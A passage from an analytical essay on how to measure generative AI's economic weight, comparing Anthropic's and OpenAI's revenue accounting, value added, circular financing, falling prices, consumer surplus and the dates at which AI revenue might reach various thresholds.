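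The combined net figure can still be estimated as a range. If 40% of Anthropic's sales go through platforms that keep a fifth of the price, its $81 billion run rate becomes about $75 billion on a net basis. If the platforms keep half, it becomes about $65 billion. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives a combined net figure of $115 billion to $125 billion, compared with $131 billion when the two methods are mixed. If OpenAI's revenue is near $70 billion by Anthropic's method, as the investor estimated, the combined gross figure is about $150 billion.

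If revenue triples every year, the difference between $115 billion and $150 billion moves the date of any threshold by only three months. A difference of that size matters much more for deciding which company is ahead. In August, Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, compared Anthropic's run rate of $47 billion in May with OpenAI's of over $40 billion, and warned that the companies might calculate them differently. A gap that small could disappear if both companies used the same method.

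Mixing the methods also slightly exaggerates the industry's growth. In the example above, if a customer who spends $100 through a platform switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, the combined total rises by $20 even though the customer spends no more. Anthropic has been gaining on OpenAI for years, so some of the growth in the combined total probably comes from this effect.

### How Anthropic calculates its run rate

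Ehsan gives the formula from the filing:

run rate = 13 × usage fees in the last 28 days + 12 × one month's subscription fees

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, so the first term covers almost exactly a year. An extra $100 million of usage in four weeks adds $1.3 billion to the run rate. In October the run rate rose by about $10 billion. If the whole increase came from usage fees, it would take less than $800 million of additional usage over four weeks.

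Anthropic warns that nobody outside the company has verified its run rate and that holidays can make it swing. The figure can also include fees from customers the company later finds to have broken its usage policies. But the accounts give some reason to trust it. Third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. That is close to $68 billion, the average of the $65 billion run rate reported for the end of July and the roughly $71 billion Ehsan calculates for the end of September. The run rate seems to describe recent sales fairly, and the danger is in treating it as a prediction.

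This also means that Anthropic's run rate can't have been above $100 billion in September, although press reports suggested it was. The reports most likely attributed the combined figure for Anthropic and OpenAI, which You and Bye put at $105 billion in August, to Anthropic alone. Extrapolation could also have produced the mistake. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters, and applying that pace to July's $65 billion gives about $118 billion by the end of September.

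### Following one payment through four companies

Gross revenue includes money that a company passes on to others, and so does net revenue, to a lesser extent. Value added, which is sales minus payments to other firms for inputs, excludes that money.

Suppose a family pays $100 for an app that runs on an AI model. The app maker pays $60 to the lab that developed the model, the lab pays $30 to a cloud provider for computing, and the cloud provider spends $15 on chips. For simplicity, the chip maker buys nothing.

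| Company | Sales | Paid to the next company | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| AI lab | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud provider | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| Chip maker | $15 | – | $15 |
| Total | $205 | | $100 |

The four companies report combined sales of $205, but the family spent only $100, which is also the companies' total value added. The chip maker's $15 is counted in the sales of all four companies. If the whole AI industry had the same proportions and reported combined sales of $2.05 trillion, comparing those sales with gross world product would put AI's share at 1.6%. The correct share, based on $1 trillion of value added, would be 0.8%.

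Chips complicate this because they last for years. Statisticians count a chip as an investment when the cloud provider buys it, so they don't subtract its price from the provider's value added. GDP would therefore include both the $15 chip and the family's $100, probably in different years. The total of $115 is still far below $205. Net domestic product avoids this overlap by subtracting the wear on equipment.

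The distinction matters in 2026 because companies are buying chips well ahead of the sales they hope to make. Furman estimates that US spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. That is over $400 billion a year, more than twice what the generative AI industry was earning worldwide in June. AI therefore currently accounts for more economic activity through construction than through use.

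Exponential View's estimate of $175 billion for the industry excludes double counting, so it corresponds to the $100 in the example. Its 0.14% share of gross world product is therefore a reasonable figure for everything that customers' payments support along the chain, though slightly too high because some of the money goes to electricity companies and other suppliers outside AI. Adding the labs' revenue to that of the cloud providers and chip makers who supply them would be a much worse mistake.

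### Anthropic's accounts in 2026

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing Bloomberg, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion before the company published its accounts for the quarter. The amended filing gave the figure as $16.956 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Computing is by far the largest cost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year, and Strauss and O'Reilly report that the cost rose by 64% in the second quarter and 77% in the third. Those figures are enough to work out each quarter:

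| 2026 | Revenue | Computing costs | Revenue minus computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $6.0 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $7.1 billion | $0.6 billion loss |

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, even including the cost of training new models. The third-quarter figures imply a fall to about $1.72. Anthropic attributes the quarter's operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares. Without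 that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The column for revenue minus computing gives a rough upper limit on Anthropic's value added. The figure must be lower, because the company also buys advertising, legal advice and office space, and its gross revenue includes the cloud platforms' cut. If the platforms keep a fifth of the revenue from 40% of sales, their cut was $1.4 billion in the third quarter. Value added would then be at most $5.8 billion, or about a third of revenue.

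This estimate treats all of Anthropic's computing as used up in production. But some of it went into training models that the company can sell for months afterwards, and national accounts count the development of long-lasting software as investment. Treating that training as investment would raise the estimate, but the filing's published totals don't separate training from serving customers clearly enough to show by how much.

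Quarterly growth is more informative than the level. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%, while revenue minus computing costs grew by only 19%. If both rates continued for a year, revenue would rise 4.6-fold and revenue minus computing costs about twofold. Extrapolating value added would therefore give a much later date than extrapolating revenue. But one quarter of high computing costs doesn't establish a trend, and in the second quarter revenue minus computing costs grew faster than revenue.

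Value added also depends on how Anthropic gets its computing power. Until recently it mostly bought computing as a service from cloud companies. Strauss and O'Reilly note that it now leases more equipment directly, with $161 billion of five-year leases from the chip company Broadcom, and that accountants treat these leases more like investments. If statisticians did the same, they would stop subtracting most of that cost, and Anthropic's value added would jump even if its service to customers stayed the same.

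### The $900.9 billion of commitments

By November 10, Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing and the infrastructure to support it. This is more than 11 times its run rate, but the payments stretch to 2045. EconoTimes gives the schedule:

- $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026
- $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including that first year
- nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045

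The first year's payments are 1.8 times the annualized computing costs of the third quarter. At October's run rate, Anthropic could make them and have about $10 billion left for everything else. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year, so the company has to keep growing to cover what it has already agreed to pay.

Anthropic can't easily back out of its spending commitments. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 70% of the value of seven contracts in the original filing, worth $630 billion in total, is non-cancellable. The full bill will also exceed $900.9 billion. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments not included in the total the company stated a week earlier.

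These commitments should not count toward a revenue threshold. They show how much Anthropic expects to sell, and they will become revenue for its suppliers, but the customers who are supposed to pay for the computing power haven't yet agreed to anything. The commitments are still useful to a forecaster because they make it more likely that Anthropic will have enough computing power to serve more demand. Computing power was the main constraint in the argument against Larsen's trend.

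### Low profit with high economic weight, and the reverse

Profit is only one part of value added. A company may produce a great deal and still have no profit because it spends everything it earns on researchers' salaries, or because it has just committed to more computing power than it can use. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that has to pay for its leased planes whether or not anyone is on board. Anthropic orders computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so its profit in any quarter depends heavily on how well it predicted demand a year or more earlier.

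Similar businesses can differ far more in profit than in revenue. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had about $5.7 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around −122%, a loss of about $7 billion. In the same quarter, Anthropic had $4.7 billion of revenue and lost $1.7 billion. OpenAI's loss was about four times as large, but that didn't mean its products mattered less to the economy. The OpenAI figures are unaudited and may use different definitions.

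Competition can keep a whole industry's profits low indefinitely. Jonathan Tower, an investor quoted by Forlini, thinks AI could become the most consequential technology of our lifetime and still cause some of the worst investment losses of a generation. If he is right, AI could transform the economy without the industry's profits ever reaching the chosen threshold.

Conversely, a company can profit without producing anything. Amazon's net income for the second quarter of 2026 included a $53.4 billion pre-tax gain, mostly because its stake in Anthropic had become more valuable. GDP excludes such gains. In Anthropic's own accounts, its rising valuation caused a loss. The company reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94.3 billion came from convertible notes and similar contracts. These will turn into shares, and Anthropic has to record a loss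 as the shares it owes become more valuable.

For the third quarter alone, "profit" could mean a net loss of $23.3 billion, an operating loss of $0.6 billion or an "adjusted" operating profit of $2.5 billion, which Nolan explains excludes pay in shares and the charitable charges. Revenue is ambiguous too, but switching from gross to net booking can't make $17 billion negative. Anyone who uses a profit threshold should specify which profit they mean. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft may have done so in wording that never became public.

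A company can also make an operating profit while adding little to the economy as a whole. If an AI lab earns $10 billion by taking customers from software firms, its value added rises and theirs falls. Measuring the net effect requires figures for both.

### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owed Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing when it first filed for an IPO. A week later, its commitment to Google's cloud had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

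In circular finance, investors fund a company that spends the money on the investors' own products. Suppose a cloud provider invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends all of it on the provider's computers. The provider reports $10 billion more in sales, and if running those computers costs it $6 billion, it also reports $4 billion more in profit. The lab's revenue hasn't changed, because its customers haven't bought anything more. If other investors see the provider's growth as a sign of demand and value the lab more highly, the provider can also record a gain on its stake.

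Circular finance makes some measures of AI's importance unreliable:

- **Sales of chips and cloud computing** are the most exposed. Ehsan points out that some of what Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic comes back as cloud spending, so it is hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment. A forecaster who extrapolates Nvidia's revenue, as Erdil did, has the same problem.
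- **Investors' profits** can be distorted twice, by the sales and by the rising value of their stakes.
- **GDP** correctly includes the data centers, because people really built them. But it counts a data center at its cost, even if nobody ever wants to use it.
- **AI labs' revenue** is less exposed, since it comes from their customers. It becomes circular when a supplier or investor pays those customers to buy, or is a large customer itself.

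Circular finance seems to have had little effect at Anthropic so far. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money in its history. Its computing costs for the first nine months of 2026 alone were almost $19 billion, and customers must have paid for most of that. OpenAI's reported loss suggests that it depended much more on outside money, at least in the first quarter, when its costs were more than double its revenue.

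Anthropic's financial position may change as its larger bills come due. Its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is almost the same as its revenue run rate, but the money came from investors. If Anthropic spends it on computing, its suppliers' sales will rise whether or not its own do.

### Matching the measure to the threshold

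| Threshold | Most suitable measure |
|---|---|
| $100 billion of profit | Cumulative profit from operations, without gains or losses on shares and notes |
| One company earning $100 billion to $10 trillion | That company's revenue, booked the same way every year |
| The largest companies | Reported annual sales |
| The world's wage bill | What users of AI pay for it, counted once |
| Gross world product | Value added along the whole AI chain |
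| Faster economic growth | The yearly rise in what users pay, combined with a value multiplier estimated on the same basis |

The wage-bill threshold should be compared with users' total payments, because an employer who replaces a bookkeeper weighs the software's full price against the bookkeeper's pay. If the employer pays an app maker $100 and the app maker pays a lab $60 of that, counting only the lab's revenue would miss 40% of the spending that replaced wages. For a threshold based on one company's ability, such as Larsen's, the lab's own revenue is a better measure. Whether that revenue is gross or net matters little when the range runs from $100 billion to $10 trillion.

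Confusing revenue with value added causes a larger error. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 2.4 times the upper limit on its value added. If that ratio held and both measures tripled every year, Anthropic's value added would reach a tenth of gross world product nine months after its revenue did. If both doubled every year, the gap would be 15 months.

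## Falling prices and benefits that users do not pay for

Even if every company counted revenue the same way, revenue could still be a poor guide to AI's benefits, because AI gets cheaper so quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as the fall in cost for DNA sequencing and six times as fast as for computing power.

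Roodman and Bye used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different times over the past three years. For example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series, released on January 31, 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, 725 times cheaper.

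That example, a 725-fold fall in 18 months, works out to about 80-fold a year, which is much faster than average. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up. The rate also depends on the subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

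One reader objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for some of the price cuts. Such subsidies probably explain little of the fall in Anthropic's prices, since its revenue now comfortably exceeds its computing costs. They could explain more of the fall at OpenAI, which was losing far more money in early 2026.

### What buyers pay for new models

AI customers usually move to a better model instead of buying the same ability year after year, and the better model may cost as much as the old one did. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) describes the same pattern with computers. The price of a computer equivalent to a standard 2005 machine had fallen by three-quarters by 2018, but hardly anyone wanted one by then.

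Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices across the whole market fell far more slowly. He collected 21,024 list prices from 86 providers and combined the models' benchmark scores into a single measure of ability. He estimated that the price of a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. It didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

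The average list price rose by about 7% a year over the whole period. All of the 40% fall came from companies offering better models at similar prices. A statistician who followed each model's own price from month to month would have measured a fall of only 7% a year.

The two studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye describe a buyer who needs a fixed level of ability and always switches to the cheapest model that has it. Zhu describes the whole range of models on sale, including expensive ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which also looks at fixed levels of ability, estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, which is closer to the Epoch figure.

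Neither the 13-fold nor the 40% figure covers the full cost of a job. Another reader of Roodman and Bye pointed out that real work also involves failed attempts, checking, and a person who approves the result. Newer models may also use more tokens (the pieces of text AI companies charge for) on each task. When Zhu multiplied prices by the tokens needed to finish a set of tests, he couldn't establish that the cost per task had fallen, but his test was weak because he had token counts from only one date.

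### When a price cut raises revenue

Revenue is price times quantity. If the price falls 13-fold, revenue rises only if customers buy more than 13 times as much.

Suppose a company uses AI to answer a million customer emails a year at 13 cents each, so it pays $130,000. The price then falls to 1 cent. The number of customer emails is limited, but the company also starts sending AI-written follow-ups, which brings the total to three million messages a year. It now pays $30,000. AI writes three times as many messages for the company, while the revenue from them falls by 77%.

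Suppose a software firm pays the same $130,000 for a million automatic checks of its code. When the price falls to 1 cent per check, the firm can afford to check every change its programmers make in several ways, so it buys 40 million checks and its bill rises to $400,000.

So far, the industry as a whole has been more like the software firm. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose 4.7-fold during 2025. If the price of what they sold had fallen 13-fold, customers would have had to buy about 60 times as much. That would be an elasticity of demand of 1.6, as defined in the earlier wage calculation.

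The sixtyfold figure overstates how much more AI people used. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, which explains only a small part of a sixtyfold increase. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The rest of the increase would have to come from models that do the same work with much less computing. Some of it did, but much of the revenue growth came from customers paying for abilities they couldn't buy at any price a year earlier.

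The economists whom Conversable Economist quotes expect AI's share of the economy to stay small for the same reason semiconductors' share did. For decades, chips became cheaper almost as fast as their quality-adjusted output grew, so sales stayed a modest share of GDP. AI could well follow this pattern eventually, but the economists' claim that AI revenue "grow[s] only moderately" does not fit 2026, when the two leading companies' combined revenue more than quadrupled between the start of the year and the autumn.

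### Consumer surplus

Consumer surplus is what users would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay. Take three people who would pay at most $60, $25 and $8 a month for a chatbot:

| Monthly price | Who subscribes | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | The first two | $40 | $40 + $5 = $45 |
| $5 | All three | $15 | $55 + $20 + $3 = $78 |

The price cut reduces revenue by almost two-thirds but raises consumer surplus by almost three-quarters. A forecaster who looked only at revenue would conclude that the chatbot had become less important.

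The first widely quoted estimate for generative AI was about $97 billion for Americans in 2024. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson published it in a newspaper article, which Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes. They compared it with roughly $7 billion of US revenue at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. In a presentation, Collis showed the calculation:

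82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months = $97 billion

The $97 billion estimate is probably too high for 2024. Its value per user, $98, matches the average from a July 2025 survey, so the calculation seems to apply a 2025 valuation to 2024's users. A smaller survey in December 2024 found that the median user would give up AI for a month for 52 cents.

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the method and newer figures. In March 2026 the researchers asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it gives an average value per user.

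That average was $124.50 a month, which comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million users, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. All the increase after March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly.

The survey participants came from an online panel and didn't have to give anything up, and people often answer differently when real money is involved. The survey measured how much money people would accept to give up AI, which is usually more than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this is the right measure for something people already have, but it makes the estimate larger than the textbook definition would.

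The total also depends heavily on a small group of users. The median user wanted only about $11 a month, and if every user had wanted that amount, the total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. About 12% of respondents refused even $500. The researchers counted them as valuing AI at exactly $500, so they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average, or almost half of the total. Nobody knows how much more than $500 they would have wanted.

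Some omissions make the estimate too low. It covers only adults under 65, and losing AI for a year might harm a user more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month. It also leaves out most of what businesses gain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users receive far more than AI companies earn, but their comparison favors that conclusion. They set the 2026 surplus against $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, a figure taken from a forecast published in the middle of that year. If half of the industry's revenue, which was running at $175 billion a year in June 2026, came from the United States, American customers were paying about $87 billion a year. The surplus was then about $2 for every dollar of revenue, compared with $14 in the 2024 estimate. These ratios aren't fully comparable, because most of the newer revenue comes from businesses. The surplus grew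 by 58% between July 2025 and July 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue grew 3.5-fold in less than eight months of 2026. If the surveys are roughly right, revenue has been catching up with the benefits to individuals.

### What innovators keep

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. He compared the gains from better technology in American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 with the profit that companies made from it above the normal return on their investments. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give his result as about 3%.

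The 2.2% comes from two other numbers. Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the gains, and he judged that this extra profit shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors copy the innovation. The benefits to everyone else continue. If people discount future gains by 9% a year, for example, the innovator's share of the total is

7% × 9 / (9 + 20) = 2.2%

Dividing AI revenue by 2.2% overstates AI's total value, because Nordhaus measured profit above a normal return, while most of an AI company's revenue pays for computing and staff. For the industry's $175 billion, the calculation gives $8 trillion a year, or about 6% of gross world product, which economists could hardly have overlooked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues run into the same problem when they describe the gap between revenue and consumer surplus as consistent with Nordhaus's finding.

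On Nordhaus's measure, AI labs don't keep any of the gains from AI yet, because both Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made operating losses. Chip makers are probably keeping much more than Nordhaus's 2.2% at present. If Nvidia's latest annual profit of $120 billion were only 2.2% of the gains, those gains would be about $5.5 trillion a year. Chip makers may not keep such a large share, because much of the profit comes from data centers that companies are building for future use.

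Whether AI labs will keep only 2.2% in the long run depends on competition. A lab's advantage in any one ability seems to disappear much faster than 20% a year. The cost of a newly reached benchmark score falls by 66% in the next quarter, which suggests that a company can charge a premium for it for only a few months. But a lab that always has the best model can charge a premium for each new ability, and very few companies can afford the computing power to compete. Nordhaus's average covers thousands of products, many of them easy to copy. It would be surprising if labs kept as little as 2.2% while computing power was scarce, but it is quite plausible once several companies can sell equally good models.

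### From cheaper AI to economic growth

Hulten's theorem also turns a price fall into an estimate of economic growth: a cheaper input raises total output by roughly its sales as a share of GDP times the proportional saving. For large savings, economists use the natural logarithm of the price change. In the version that Baqaee and Farhi prove, both sides are changes in logarithms. AI sales were about 0.15% of gross world product in the summer of 2026, and the logarithm of 13 is 2.56, so

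0.15% × 2.56 = 0.38%

Cheaper AI would then add about 0.4 percentage points to world growth each year, an eighth of the 3.1% that the IMF expects for 2026. That is about $490 billion of extra output in a year, or $2.60 for each dollar of AI sales.

This estimate may be too high, because customers' costs haven't fallen 13-fold. Zhu's 40% annual fall (0.51 in logarithms) gives a contribution of only 0.08 points. His index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026, so the contribution for that period would be about zero.

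US data fit the lower figure better. If half of AI sales are in the United States, those sales equal about 0.29% of US GDP. A 13-fold fall in price would then add 0.75 percentage points to US growth, which should be noticeable. Zhu's rate would add 0.15 points, which could easily go unnoticed, and economists have so far found only small effects on productivity.

**The estimate may also be too low**, because the theorem is reliable only for small changes and uses AI's share of the economy before the price falls. If AI sales triple over the year, their share rises from 0.15% to 0.45%. Using the average, 0.30%, doubles the contribution to almost 0.8 points. Baqaee and Farhi made a similar adjustment for the change in oil's share when they estimated the damage from the oil shocks.

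If customers respond to lower prices by spending more on AI, its share grows and the simple calculation is too low. If they spend less, as the company with the emails did, its share shrinks and the calculation is too high. Revenue indicates which is happening. But the adjustment wrongly attributes all growth in AI's share to lower prices, when some of it comes from better models and wider adoption.

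A more basic reason why the figure may be too low is that AI can replace labor, which is a much larger part of the economy than AI sales. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem based on labor costs:

19.9% of tasks × 175.1% higher productivity × 57% labor share = 19.9% more output

That gain is spread over ten years, so it is about 1.8% a year, almost five times the estimate from AI sales. But the calculation treats a productivity gain of 175% as a small change. Making workers 2.75 times as productive is a change of 1.01 in logarithms, and using that instead of 1.75 gives output about 12% higher after ten years, or 1.2% a year, which is still three times the estimate from AI sales. Both figures assume that AI is used for all the tasks it could do.

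Thresholds based on growth depend heavily on the price measure. If prices fell 13-fold a year, AI sales would have to be 2.7% of gross world product, or about $3.5 trillion, to add the 7 percentage points that would bring world growth to Nadella's 10%. If prices fell by 40% a year, AI sales would have to be 14% of gross world product, or about $17 trillion. Hulten's theorem isn't accurate for changes this large, so this fivefold difference is only a rough guide to how much the price measure matters. If revenue triples annually, it would take about a year and a half to grow fivefold.

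### Revenue without much benefit

Revenue can overstate AI's benefits as well as understate them, because a sale shows only that the customer expected the product to be worth the price.

Some customers are still finding out whether AI is worth what they pay for it. A company may buy AI subscriptions for all its employees because competitors have done so, then cancel half of them a year later. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the industry's revenue comes from trials like this. Large customers who renew are better evidence of benefit than new ones, so it would be useful if AI companies published their cancellations.

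AI can also take sales from other products without adding much to economic output. If a business cancels a $100 translation program and pays $100 for an AI model that translates equally well, AI revenue rises by $100 but the economy produces no more. Part of the revenue that AI takes from ordinary software, search advertising and outsourced call centers is this kind of substitution.

Competition between AI companies' customers can have a similar effect. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate partly to win customers from their rivals. If all of them automate equally, no firm's market share changes, so the gains cancel out. The firms' own customers may still benefit, because they get more for their money if the firms use AI to make more goods. The spending is wasted only when all it does is help rivals compete. For example, ten charities might pay for AI to write longer applications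 for the same grant, and the foundation might then pay for AI to summarize them. AI companies would earn money from the charities and the foundation, but the foundation would still have the same amount to give away.

AI can also do work that wasn't worth doing, or do it badly. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Work below that standard can still save time, but a customer who pays $10 for a draft and then spends an hour fixing it gains much less than the sale suggests.

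GDP deals with some of these problems automatically. When a business buys AI as an input, GDP rises only if the business then produces more or better final goods. But when a household buys a subscription, GDP includes the full price whether or not anyone uses it.

There is decent evidence that much of the spending achieves something. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* reviews controlled trials and finds large productivity gains for particular tasks and firms, often with better quality. Highfill and Samuels's *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, finds that industries using more AI charge their customers lower prices, partly because their labor and materials cost less. The second result is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if businesses were passing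 on some of AI's benefits, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most AI revenue is waste.

### How far a threshold could move

Suppose a forecaster chooses a revenue threshold of $1 trillion, assuming that AI would then bring $1 trillion of benefits. The table shows how the threshold changes if benefits are larger or smaller than revenue, and how much earlier or later revenue would reach the new threshold.

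| Assumption | Revenue threshold | Change in date if revenue triples annually | Change in date if it doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users get $14 of surplus per dollar paid, as in the 2024 estimate | $67 billion | 2.5 years earlier | 3.9 years earlier |
| Users get $2 of surplus per dollar paid, the rough US ratio in mid-2026 | $333 billion | 1 year earlier | 1.6 years earlier |
| Half of revenue brings no net benefit | $2 trillion | 8 months later | 1 year later |
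| Three-quarters of revenue brings no net benefit | $4 trillion | 1.3 years later | 2 years later |

The first row isn't believable for 2026, because the industry has already earned far more than $67 billion a year, which would mean AI had already passed the threshold. The middle two rows seem the most reasonable range. They differ by a factor of six, or about 20 months of growth if revenue triples every year.

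Consumer surplus lowers only some thresholds. It should count for a forecaster using Karnofsky's definition, because the industrial revolution changed how people lived as well as what they bought. But most of it never appears in GDP, so it can't bring forward the date when the world economy grows by 10% or 30% a year. It also doesn't affect a threshold based on the wage bill, which depends on how AI's price compares with human pay.

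Falling prices also change what a fixed dollar threshold means. If the price of a given ability keeps falling by 40% a year, $1 trillion at the start of 2030 will buy as much AI as $6 trillion would have in mid-2026. If the price falls 13-fold a year, it will buy as much as $7,900 trillion would have, which is more than 60 times gross world product. The benefit would be smaller than that, because most of the extra work wouldn't be worth having. The 13-fold figure is a good measure of how quickly an existing ability becomes affordable, but using it to convert future revenue into benefits would overstate them.

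Some of the proposed thresholds already allow for unpaid benefits. Greenblatt's $600 billion assumes a value multiplier of 10, and the $2 trillion in the reply to Erdil assumes that AI companies keep a tenth of the value they create. Reducing either figure again because users get more than they pay for would count the same benefit twice.

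## How far apart the implied dates fall

The dates given so far for each threshold start from different companies and months, so comparing them requires a single starting figure. Based on the latest reports, that figure is lower than it looked in early autumn. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. It was presumably near $50 billion at the end of October too, which makes the combined run rate about $131 billion. If OpenAI counted cloud sales the way Anthropic does, the total would be about $150 billion.

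From there, $20 trillion is 153 times present revenue. With tripling every year, it takes

ln(153) / ln(3) = 5.03 / 1.10 = 4.6 years

which means May 2031. The table repeats this calculation for the other thresholds and for two other growth factors, one of them the 7.5-fold annual pace that Epoch AI measured for the first part of 2026. The last column uses a path that Erdil proposed, in which growth slows as revenue rises.

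| Revenue | What it stands for | 7.5-fold a year | Tripling | Doubling | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $100 billion of profit in one year, at a 25% margin | May 2027 | Nov 2027 | June 2028 | Dec 2027 |
| $717 billion | Amazon's 2025 sales | Sept 2027 | May 2028 | April 2029 | Nov 2028 |
| $1 trillion | Midpoint of Larsen's range | Nov 2027 | Sept 2028 | Oct 2029 | July 2029 |
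| $1.2 trillion | Greenblatt's level, about 1% of world output | Dec 2027 | Nov 2028 | Jan 2030 | Dec 2029 |
| $2 trillion | Remote work, if AI companies keep a tenth of its value | March 2028 | April 2029 | Oct 2030 | May 2031 |
| $3 trillion | Amodei's example | May 2028 | Sept 2029 | May 2031 | Sept 2032 |
| $10 trillion | Top of Larsen's range | Dec 2028 | Oct 2030 | early 2033 | early 2039 |
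| $20 trillion | Erdil's pay for all remote work | April 2029 | May 2031 | early 2034 | late 2044 |
| $33 trillion | Half the world's pay | July 2029 | Nov 2031 | Oct 2034 | 2050 |
| $63 trillion | Half of world output | Nov 2029 | June 2032 | Sept 2035 | 2060 |
| $126 trillion | All of world output | March 2030 | early 2033 | Sept 2036 | 2075 |

These dates are for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Some of the thresholds, including Larsen's, apply to a single company. Anthropic alone would reach any of them about five months later if revenue triples each year, or eight months later if it doubles. The whole generative AI industry would reach them about seven months earlier than the two companies if its revenue has been tripling annually since June.

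The 7.5-fold column is already out of date. Combined revenue rose from $30 billion to $131 billion in the first ten months of 2026, or 5.9-fold a year, and more recent growth is slower. The column's dates are best read as the earliest anyone could defend.

With steady tripling, AI revenue reaches $20 trillion only 2.7 years after it reaches $1 trillion. On the slowing path, the gap is more than 15 years. Whether AI has to earn $1 trillion or $20 trillion to transform the economy is therefore a fairly minor question if revenue keeps tripling, but a very important one if growth slows.

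The growth assumption affects the dates for high thresholds much more than those for low ones. Across the four columns, the dates for $1 trillion in revenue span about two years, from November 2027 to October 2029. The dates for $20 trillion span over 15 years, and those for all of world output span 45 years.

### Erdil's slowing path

Erdil's curve lies between exponential and linear growth. Under linear growth, the growth rate halves every time revenue doubles, because the same number of dollars is added to a base twice as large. In his preferred path, the rate falls by only about 30% per doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before:

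years = time for first doubling × (1.43ⁿ − 1) / 0.43

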